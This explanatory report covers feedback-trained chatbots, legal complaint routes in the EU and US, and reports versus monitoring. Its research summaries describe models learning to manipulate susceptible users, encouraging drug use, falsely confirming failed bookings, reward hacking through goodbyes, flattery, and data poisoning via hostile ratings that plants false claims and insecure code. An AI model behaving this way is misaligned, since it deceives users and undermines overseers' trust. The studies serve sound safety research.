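*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from simply training models towards answers that users praised and away from those they criticised. After training on conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, the small model Vicuna-7B still scored 6.09 on a test of short questions, but its score on a harder test fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved on both tests after training on conversations from WildChat. The researchers also noticed that some users praise a model for answering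 improper requests, and training on that praise would teach the model to answer more of them.

All these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading chatbots. There is also some evidence from a major product, ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI trained reward models on users' feedback about untrue answers, together with other labelled comparisons, which made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from users' feedback.

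### Manipulation learned from feedback

Some people give high ratings to answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such people, using other language models to simulate the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds, each time having it talk to the simulated users and then training it on their ratings using KTO.

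In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. In another, a travel chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. The researchers also tested advice about risky choices and questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the travel chatbot was telling users that their failed bookings had gone through.

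The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, using descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not hint at gullibility.

Both user reports and monitoring could miss this kind of fault. The susceptible users were pleased with their answers, so they would have had no reason to complain. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. A grader reading the conversations would be more likely to catch the fault, at least when the model openly encouraged drug use, but the judges the researchers tried often missed subtler manipulation.

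The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment does not show how common such users are. But the 2% result means that a small share of them would be enough to cause the problem.

The later test at Meta used real people, and its results were milder. Han and colleagues combined the reward for hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each:

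| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. That gain is small compared with the drop in helpfulness.

The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model began ending conversations. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye.

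Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially easy to influence. Han and colleagues report a more cheerful tone but no targeting of vulnerable people, though counting hearts could not have revealed any. GPT-4o became flattering partly because OpenAI trained it on thumbs-up ratings, another sign that users' ratings can push a model towards pleasing people.

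### Tampering through ratings

Some users may rate answers dishonestly to change what the model tells everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hostile user who has only the chat box and the rating buttons. Its results cast doubt on what operators have tended to assume, that millions of honest ratings would outweigh the dishonest ones.

They trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were hostile. In multiple-choice questions, the share of answers endorsing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. The model's general test scores barely moved, so a routine check before release would probably have missed the change.

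Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because the hostile ratings all favor the same change, while the honest ones concern other subjects and so do not counteract it.

The false claims were much less likely to appear when the model answered in its own words. Even 2,000 hostile ratings out of 5,000 did not produce them, and in a preliminary trial with 5,000 out of 10,000, they appeared in only 16% of answers. In programming, by contrast, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained a security weakness after training with 200 hostile ratings. Strengthening a habit that a model already has is probably easier than teaching it a new fact. A programmer who used the insecure code could not know that a stranger's ratings had encouraged it.

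Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing and filtering of feedback but did not test any defences. Commercial chatbots may have protections that the open models lacked. The researchers say they have contacted major providers.

### Comparing the remedies

An operator can balance user ratings against other rewards. At Meta, lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 prevented the repeated goodbyes and most of the loss of helpfulness, while keeping about a third of the extra hearts. Han and colleagues also suggest counting hearts only for answers that score well on helpfulness. This should avoid rewarding pointless goodbyes, but they have not tried it.

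Balancing works less well if the other rewards have the same bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that predict human preferences, using pairs of answers designed to expose a bias toward features such as flattery, length and vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time. Williams and colleagues found that mixing in safety examples did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful answers, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The safety examples did improve its scores on standard tests, which could have given an operator false confidence.

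Delayed ratings work well against lies like the travel chatbot's, because a customer who turns up at the airport without a ticket will no longer give a thumbs-up. But they are harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week, but they warn that such long-term behaviour is difficult to predict from individual answers. Rewarding a chatbot for bringing people back would also be risky, because people can return out of emotional dependence.

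Review before training can remove ratings that reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer, with mixed results. The travel chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking customers out of travelling, which the reviewer was less likely to catch. A human reviewer with access to the booking records could see that the booking tool had failed. Human review may be feasible even for a large training set. Meta's contained about 100,000 conversations with heart reactions, which one person could check in about ten months at a minute each. Reviewers would need longer for conversations where the harm builds up gradually.

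Limits on how much any one user's ratings count are meant mainly to prevent tampering. If each account could contribute at most five ratings on a subject, someone who wanted to submit 100 would need 20 accounts. An attack would take more work but still be possible. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10, which is indirect evidence that a limit need not make the model worse. But a limit would not help with the therapy chatbot, because its susceptible users could each give one sincere rating.

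For a public chatbot, I expect the best protection to come from giving ratings little weight, limiting ratings per account, and having people review highly rated conversations in sensitive areas. None of the published experiments discussed here tests that combination on real users.

### What companies have disclosed

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI explained that its reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. It did not publish the weights. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models early. In its account, OpenAI did not mention any limit on how many ratings one person can contribute.

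Han and colleagues report that Meta kept hostile examples in the data for the heart reward and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. They also recommend using the predicted number of hearts, alongside other checks, to decide whether a new model is ready for release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. But those versions had not been trained directly to earn hearts. A model that has learned to say goodbye for a higher score could pass the same check because of the goodbyes rather than the quality of its replies.

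Both accounts date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their methods since.

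## Legal routes that can force an operator to respond

An operator that trains a model on users' ratings decides for itself how much those ratings count. Most reporting channels also leave the operator free to do nothing. Some laws limit that freedom, but they differ in what they can achieve, who can use them and how quickly an answer has to come:

| What the route can achieve | Main laws | Who can start it | Deadline for an answer |
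|---|---|---|---|
| An investigation by an authority | EU AI Act, Articles 85 and 89(2); California's SB 53 | Anyone, except that Article 89(2) is for companies building on another company's model | None |
| Correction or deletion of personal data | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 16 and 17 | The person the data describe | One month, or three for a complex request |
| A decision about online content, or its removal | EU Digital Services Act; US Take It Down Act | Anyone under the EU law; the person in the image under the US law | "Timely" in the EU; 48 hours in the US |
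| An explanation or human review of a decision | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, Article 86; EU Platform Work Directive | The person the decision affects | One month; none; two weeks |

### Complaints to an authority

The AI Act sets duties for companies that build AI systems or use them in their work. Since 2 August 2026, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act has been able to complain to a supervisory authority under Article 85. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants do not need a specific interest in the case. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* lists affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations among those who can complain. A chatbot user's partner could therefore complain without ever having used the chatbot.

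The right authority depends on who made the system. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Omnibus. Its text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems:

- Systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. ChatGPT is an example.
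- Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. PPC Land, a trade publication, names Facebook, YouTube and Google Search among these.

The first group has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, regulated products such as medical devices, and some systems that banks or police forces provide. National authorities supervise those exceptions, everything outside the two groups, and most organisations that use someone else's system. For example, if an employer used ChatGPT to rank job applicants, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the employer.

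The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is the form for complaining to the AI Office. Complainants must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach. They can attach documents and write in any official EU language. The form excludes breaches of other laws, which rules out many ordinary complaints. For example, the AI Act has no general rule that a chatbot's statements about people must be true, so a schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal has to use data protection law instead.

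A valid complaint may still do little for the person who makes it. Authorities must take complaints "into account" when they supervise the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*, but that does not oblige them to settle each one. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office "may" use its powers after a complaint, but if a national authority sends it a reasoned request to look into a company, it must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, explain why. Someone with strong evidence might therefore do better to persuade a national authority to make such a request.

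If the AI Office does act, it has powers that complainants lack. It can order a company to keep relevant data, such as logs it would otherwise delete. It can also inspect premises, order changes and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys. PPC Land puts the maximum fine for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The money goes into the EU budget, and the procedure includes no compensation for the complainant, who may get a safer product along with everyone else. The AI Office can also close a case by accepting a company's promise to comply.

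The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies in the middle of the supply chain, such as a vendor that builds a shop's chatbot on another company's model. If the model's provider withholds technical documentation that the AI Act entitles the vendor to, the vendor can email a signed form explaining why it qualifies to complain and what the provider did wrong, preferably with evidence. The vendor cannot use the channel merely because the model refuses to discuss BB guns, since that may make the model a poor fit for the shop but does not breach the provider's duties.

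Vendors may also hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on. PPC Land reports that the supplier can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a case.

Only people with a professional connection to a model provider, or to a company that the AI Office supervises, can report anonymously. They can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets them answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

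An insider can know about problems that users cannot see, such as a safety test that managers ignored. But if a small vendor built a hospital's AI scribe on another company's model, a nurse there who distrusts the scribe would not qualify, because the AI Office supervises neither the vendor nor the hospital. The Commission's pages on the three channels include no figures for complaints received or corrections made, so it is too early to judge the channels by results.

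California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, but must give the date, describe what happened and explain why it qualifies.

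Few complaints will qualify. The definition covers incidents such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A false conviction falls far outside it. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and it does not have to provide a remedy to the person who reports. It must start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, which may show whether the public ever reports anything that developers have missed.

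### Correcting false personal data

The schoolteacher has a stronger claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law requires personal data to be accurate and protects the people the data describe, whether or not they use the system. She can ask the operator what data it holds about her and tell it to correct or delete anything false. A screenshot would help, if she can get one. The operator has to respond within a month, though it can take two more if the request is complex.

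If the operator refuses to correct the problem, the affected person can complain to a data protection authority, which can order a correction and impose a fine, or they can take the operator to court. A court can also award compensation if the breach harmed them, for example by causing them to lose a job.

In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained about OpenAI to Austria's data protection authority because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI provides ChatGPT to Europeans through an Irish company. In March 2025 the Irish authority was still dealing with it.

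That month noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, for a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT had falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it had correctly given his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer produced the false claims. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

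A change to the whole product gave the man some practical relief before any ruling, while a simple request to correct a date was still unresolved after eleven months. The one-month deadline applies to the operator's first answer. If that answer is no, the person has to wait for an authority or a court.

Both complaints also raise the legal question of whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store such data, so people's rights apply to the chatbot's output, not to the model itself. Later that year, the EU's data protection authorities jointly concluded that the answer depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, an operator could comply by filtering the false conviction out of every answer. If the model does contain the data, the operator may have to change the model's weights, which is hard to do reliably.

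A working filter would give the teacher most of what she needs, since it would stop parents and employers from reading the false claim. noyb objects that a filter hides the claim without removing it, and that a later version might bring it back. An authority could address this by ordering the operator to show after each update that the claim has not returned, whichever method the operator uses.

### Notices that start a clock

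The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies that host what other people post. Anyone can send such a company a notice about content they believe is illegal. The notice should say exactly where the content is, explain why it is illegal and, in most cases, include the sender's name and email address. The company must make a timely decision and tell the sender what it decided, but the Act sets no fixed deadline.

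A sender who disagrees with the platform's decision has at least six months to complain to the platform, which cannot rely on software alone to decide the complaint. She can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs her little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules.

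These rules would help the schoolteacher if someone posted the chatbot's false claim on a social network. They are a poor fit for the chatbot itself, because its answer appears in a private conversation and she has no link to put in a notice.

The US Take It Down Act sets a much firmer deadline, but only for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' posts have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request from that person. The duty also covers realistic AI fakes, and platforms must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person has to sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that they did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that fail to comply, but the Act gives the person no right to sue them for missing the deadline.

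The Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and it gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. A platform that is unsure about a request therefore has a strong reason to grant it. This helps victims, but it also makes the process attractive to people who want to suppress a lawful image.

A scandal in early 2026 showed what such laws can and cannot do. Users of the social network X were asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and women complained on X about the images of themselves. On 9 January X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing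 pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

The case cannot show whether the 48-hour rule works, because platforms did not have to offer the removal process until four months later. It does show why removal alone would not have been enough. Suppose users posted one new fake of a woman every hour, she reported each one immediately and X took the full 48 hours to remove it. After two days there would always be about

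1 per hour × 48 hours = 48 images

online. She would also have to keep looking for them. Only a change to Grok could stop the supply, and X made its changes amid public anger and pressure from governments. That sequence does not prove which of these moved the company, but it gives little reason to credit individual removal requests.

The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so many of the images would also not have qualified. A fake image of a woman in a bikini can humiliate her without meeting that definition.

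From 2 December 2026, the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, also bans systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A developer breaks the ban even if it intended the system for something else, provided that the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design or features, without the system being significantly modified.

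Those safeguards must include measures to correct "observed or reported misuse". An operator therefore has to address misuse that victims report as well as misuse it finds through its own monitoring, and an ignored report could be evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. But the bikini pictures may fall outside this ban too, and a victim who wants one image removed still has to send the platform a notice.

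### Review and explanation of decisions

Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan and no person considers the case. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents, but it must then let her give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The GDPR also lets her demand meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The lender normally has a month to respond.

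Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights more useful. In December 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender and a credit agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. In February 2025 the court considered the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to an authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

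The right to give one's side is particularly valuable when a system doesn't account for someone's circumstances. For example, an applicant whose form had no box for a new job contract can show the contract to a person. But Article 22 of the GDPR does not spell out what makes a review fair. It also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many systems in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the software's recommendation. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, so the text may change.

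Article 86 of the AI Act should help with decisions that a person makes with AI's assistance. According to AKOS's *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, guidance from a Slovenian regulator, it applies when three conditions are met:

- An organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system from a list in the Act, which includes credit scoring and recruitment but, for this purpose, not critical infrastructure.
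- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.
- The person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to review or change the decision.

People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not amend it, and according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, provisions the Omnibus does not address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the main duties for the listed high-risk systems now do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The postponed part of the Act includes the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain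 until then.

The lender might be exempt even after 2027. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2030, but a private lender could perhaps keep using an old scoring model outside the rules for as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

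Applicants may also not know to ask, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them has been postponed too. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists the duty with a grace period. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. A worker can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported, even if a manager gave final approval. If the company suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the company must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the company must reverse it promptly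 or, if that is impossible, compensate her. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

The directive also requires companies to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If a company finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps that can include changing the system or no longer using it.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A driver usually cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if her government is late, she may have to rely on the GDPR and existing employment law.

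### How operators resist, and what collective action adds

People who invoke a legal right often have to argue about whether it applies. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of an organisation responsible for an AI system. It traces each dispute through news reports, official statements and legal documents, and identifies six kinds of resistance: denying responsibility, denying or minimising the harm, disputing people's right to complain, defending the system, keeping it secret, and making small or slow concessions.

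Responsibility is easy to dispute when several companies are involved. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. When applicants accused the company of discrimination, it argued that employers made the hiring decisions and that only they could be liable. A court rejected that argument, though the case remained unresolved. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline described the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

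UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer, faces a class action over an algorithm used in decisions about patients' care. It has described the tool as only advisory and tried to limit how much the patients' lawyers could learn about it. To test the claim that the tool is only advisory, the lawyers would need records of how often staff departed from its advice, which the company holds. The same claim would be especially useful to an operator in Europe, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone.

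A group can answer such arguments more easily than one person, because its members share the cost of lawyers and can show that separate complaints have a common cause. Public interest groups coordinated several lawsuits against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, over harm to teenagers. The suits were unresolved when the researchers wrote, but the company had already introduced age verification. A group can also change the law. Survivors of deepfake harassment and their supporters campaigned for years for what became the Take It Down Act.

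Having many people object is not enough if the operator has little to lose. In São Paulo, a coalition challenged facial recognition on the metro, but the authorities defended it as necessary for public safety and said abandoning it would cost more than keeping it. In 2020, by contrast, the UK government took only weeks to drop an algorithm that had marked down school-leavers' exam grades. The students could see the harm immediately and trace it to one decision, and the government had teachers' own grades ready as a replacement. Four of the 43 disputes had both clear harm and an easy alternative, and all four ended within the year they began.

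These comparisons can suggest why some challenges succeed, but not how often they do. The researchers chose well-documented disputes with identifiable opponents, mostly ones that had attracted publicity. This selection probably leaves out groups that complained quietly without success and companies that fixed a problem after the first letter.

Even a clear legal victory may not get a problem corrected. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition database, for breaking the GDPR. The company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no office or customers in Europe and that European law doesn't apply to it. Authorities have few ways to collect from a company with no assets in their territory.

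In Idaho, disabled people went to court after a formula cut their budgets for care. The state called the formula a trade secret, so their lawyers stopped trying to prove that the calculation was wrong and argued that the state had denied their clients a fair chance to challenge it. That argument succeeded, and in 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement for the formula. The state had still not fully put the replacement in place fourteen years after the dispute began.

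## Dividing the work between reports and monitoring

Even where the law requires an operator to answer complaints, the operator can usually decide how much to spend on handling them and how much on looking for problems itself. The right division depends on the harms its system can cause.

### Who can see the harm

For each possible harm, an operator can ask whether the affected person could notice it and whether the operator's own data contain evidence of it. The answers give four combinations:

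| | The operator's data contain it | The operator's data do not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person can notice it | A chatbot puts Thai characters into an answer to an English question | A lender refuses an applicant whose new job contract has no place on the form |
| The affected person cannot notice it | An AI agent breaks into a statistics portal and leaves the owner unaware | A hiring tool underrates applicants from one region, and each gets an ordinary rejection letter |

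Either reports or monitoring can find the stray Thai characters, and a program that counts them takes very few resources to run. Only the applicant can tell the lender about her contract, so the lender needs a reporting channel. The operator has to search its logs to find the break-in.

The hiring tool is the hardest case. Rejected applicants don't know how similar people fared, and the employer never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. More reports or better monitoring of the same data won't help much. The employer has to gather new evidence, for instance by interviewing a small random sample of the people the tool would reject.

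Most systems can cause several of these kinds of harm. A hospital with an AI scribe might use software to compare the doses in each note with the recording, since it has both. It would also want the physicians' comment box and a link for patients, so that they could report mistakes only they would recognise. Technical monitoring would cover failures that nobody sees. Shah and colleagues found that in tests of Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's scribe, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, but automatic retries resolved 94.2% of those. A clinician is unlikely to report a failure that the software has already repaired, but the company could treat a rise in retries as a sign of trouble.

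### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Reports | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Starts only after someone is affected and decides to write | Can flag a problem within seconds and sometimes stop it |
| Coverage | People who notice the harm, find the channel and have time to use it | All the traffic it reads, but only for faults somebody has defined |
| False alarms | Misunderstandings and invented complaints | A share of all the sound interactions, which swamps the true flags when a fault is rare |
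| Cost | Grows with the number of reports | Defining a fault well and checking flags are expensive, while running the software is often cheap |
| Privacy | Staff see what the reporter sends, sometimes including other people's details | Software reads the conversations of people who have no complaint |
| Manipulation | Organised groups can flood the channel | Users can reword requests to avoid a flag, and a model trained against a monitor may learn to pass it |
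| Who decides what counts as a problem | The affected person, until staff judge the report | The operator |

Speed matters most when nobody can undo the harm. If a monitor could stop fatal overdoses or break-ins, an operator should not wait for people to report them.

Reports that arrive quickly can also take weeks to have any effect. Anthropic says it began investigating complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, in early March 2026. It could not reproduce the faults at first, and the last fix came on 20 April.

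Meanwhile Anthropic was losing customers' trust. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. An operator comparing the cost of a complaints team with that of a monitor should also consider the customers and trust it could lose by disbelieving accurate complaints.

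Some people who report problems also do part of the engineers' work. InfoQ describes a Claude Code user who blamed specific failures on individual instructions, such as one to be short and concise, and found a workaround that improved the results. A monitor that flagged the same bad answers would not have explained them.

Deciding what a good output looks like can be the biggest expense in monitoring. Shah and colleagues estimate that one set of marking criteria costs about $29.50 if a clinician writes it and $0.02 if a language model does. The cheaper criteria may be good enough for many checks, but an operator that uses them is relying on another model to help decide what counts as a problem.

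### A hypothetical race

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 interactions a day, each with a different person, and a fault affects 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people a day. If 1% of those people report it, the operator gets one report a day and needs about five days to receive five matching reports.

The operator also has a monitor that reads a random 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 interactions a day. On average, one of these contains the fault. The monitor's *sensitivity*, the share of real faults it flags, is 50%, so it produces an average of one true flag every two days. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of sound interactions, or about 50 a day. Collecting five true flags therefore takes about ten days, during which staff also check about 500 false ones.

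Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Situation | Time to five matching reports | Time to five true flags | False flags by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 days | 10 days | 500 |
| Nobody can notice the harm | Never | 10 days | 500 |
| The monitor has no criterion for it | 5 days | Never | 50 a day, indefinitely |
| The monitor reads all traffic | 5 days | 2.4 hours | 500 |

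If the monitor read all traffic, it would raise about 5,000 false flags a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 52 people working eight hours a day. If the operator could still check only 50 flags a day, it would again need about ten days, because only about one flag in a hundred is true. To benefit from reading all traffic, the operator would also have to hire more people or make the monitor more precise.

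If staff can check every flag, reports win this race when

reporting rate > share of traffic read × sensitivity.

Here the comparison is 1% against 0.5%. The number of users and the frequency of the fault affect both methods equally, so they cancel out. A monitor that read all the traffic with 50% sensitivity would outperform any reporting channel with a rate below 50%, and few channels could reach that rate. An operator with a good criterion and enough staff should therefore expect its monitor to be faster than reports. Reports remain essential for faults that the operator has not thought of or does not have the evidence to detect.

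The times are averages. Even with one report a day on average, the fifth would arrive after more than nine days in about one case in twenty. The example also assumes that staff recognise that the five reports describe the same fault, which is harder if they are worded differently and arrive among thousands of others. The choice of five reports is also arbitrary.

### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

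Finding a problem quickly doesn't help much if the affected people want opposite things. In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them, and in August others complained that its successor was cold.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed several older models from ChatGPT at the same time, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. The removal surprised Willison (2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*) and angered many users. One of them wrote in a forum post, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, that customer support had promised in June that no existing model would be removed.

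People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes people whose work routines broke and others who cancelled their subscriptions. According to the forum post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 8 August that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the announcement of its return to 12 August. Altman admitted that removing the older models so abruptly had been "a mistake", according to the newsletter *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*.

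Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it, for instance for work, and 6% did both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Many people objected to losing the choice itself. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This comparison is only suggestive because the first group is so small.

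The reasons remained mixed in a much larger collection of posts. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of them, the model's style or the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equivalent in 28%.

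OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model because "a subset of Plus and Pro users" wanted more time and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not restore the model.

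The 0.1% figure is an internal signal and needs to be interpreted as carefully as the posts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that the model had come back only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, while Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts in eight months. OpenAI's figure includes people who used GPT-4o without posting about it, but it does not show why they chose it or what they would lose.

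### When to defer to the people who complain

One reason to defer to affected people is that they know about losses that tests can miss. TechRepublic reports that Altman maintained GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4o in every respect. Even if GPT-5 did better on every test of reasoning and writing, someone who had built a business around GPT-4o's style still lost something those tests didn't measure.

Another argument, based on democracy, comes from Dai and colleagues, who compare AI systems to governments, which need the continuing consent of the people they govern. After voting, people must still be able to object to what a government does and withdraw their consent. By analogy, consulting the public while designing an AI system does not settle what its operator may do after release.

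Some people cannot easily leave an AI system, although an operator might argue that it is a company and unhappy customers can go elsewhere. Leaving was hard for many protesters in Lai's study, apparently because they regarded their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so a rival chatbot was no substitute. People who never chose the system, such as a user's partner or a rejected job applicant, have even less chance to leave.

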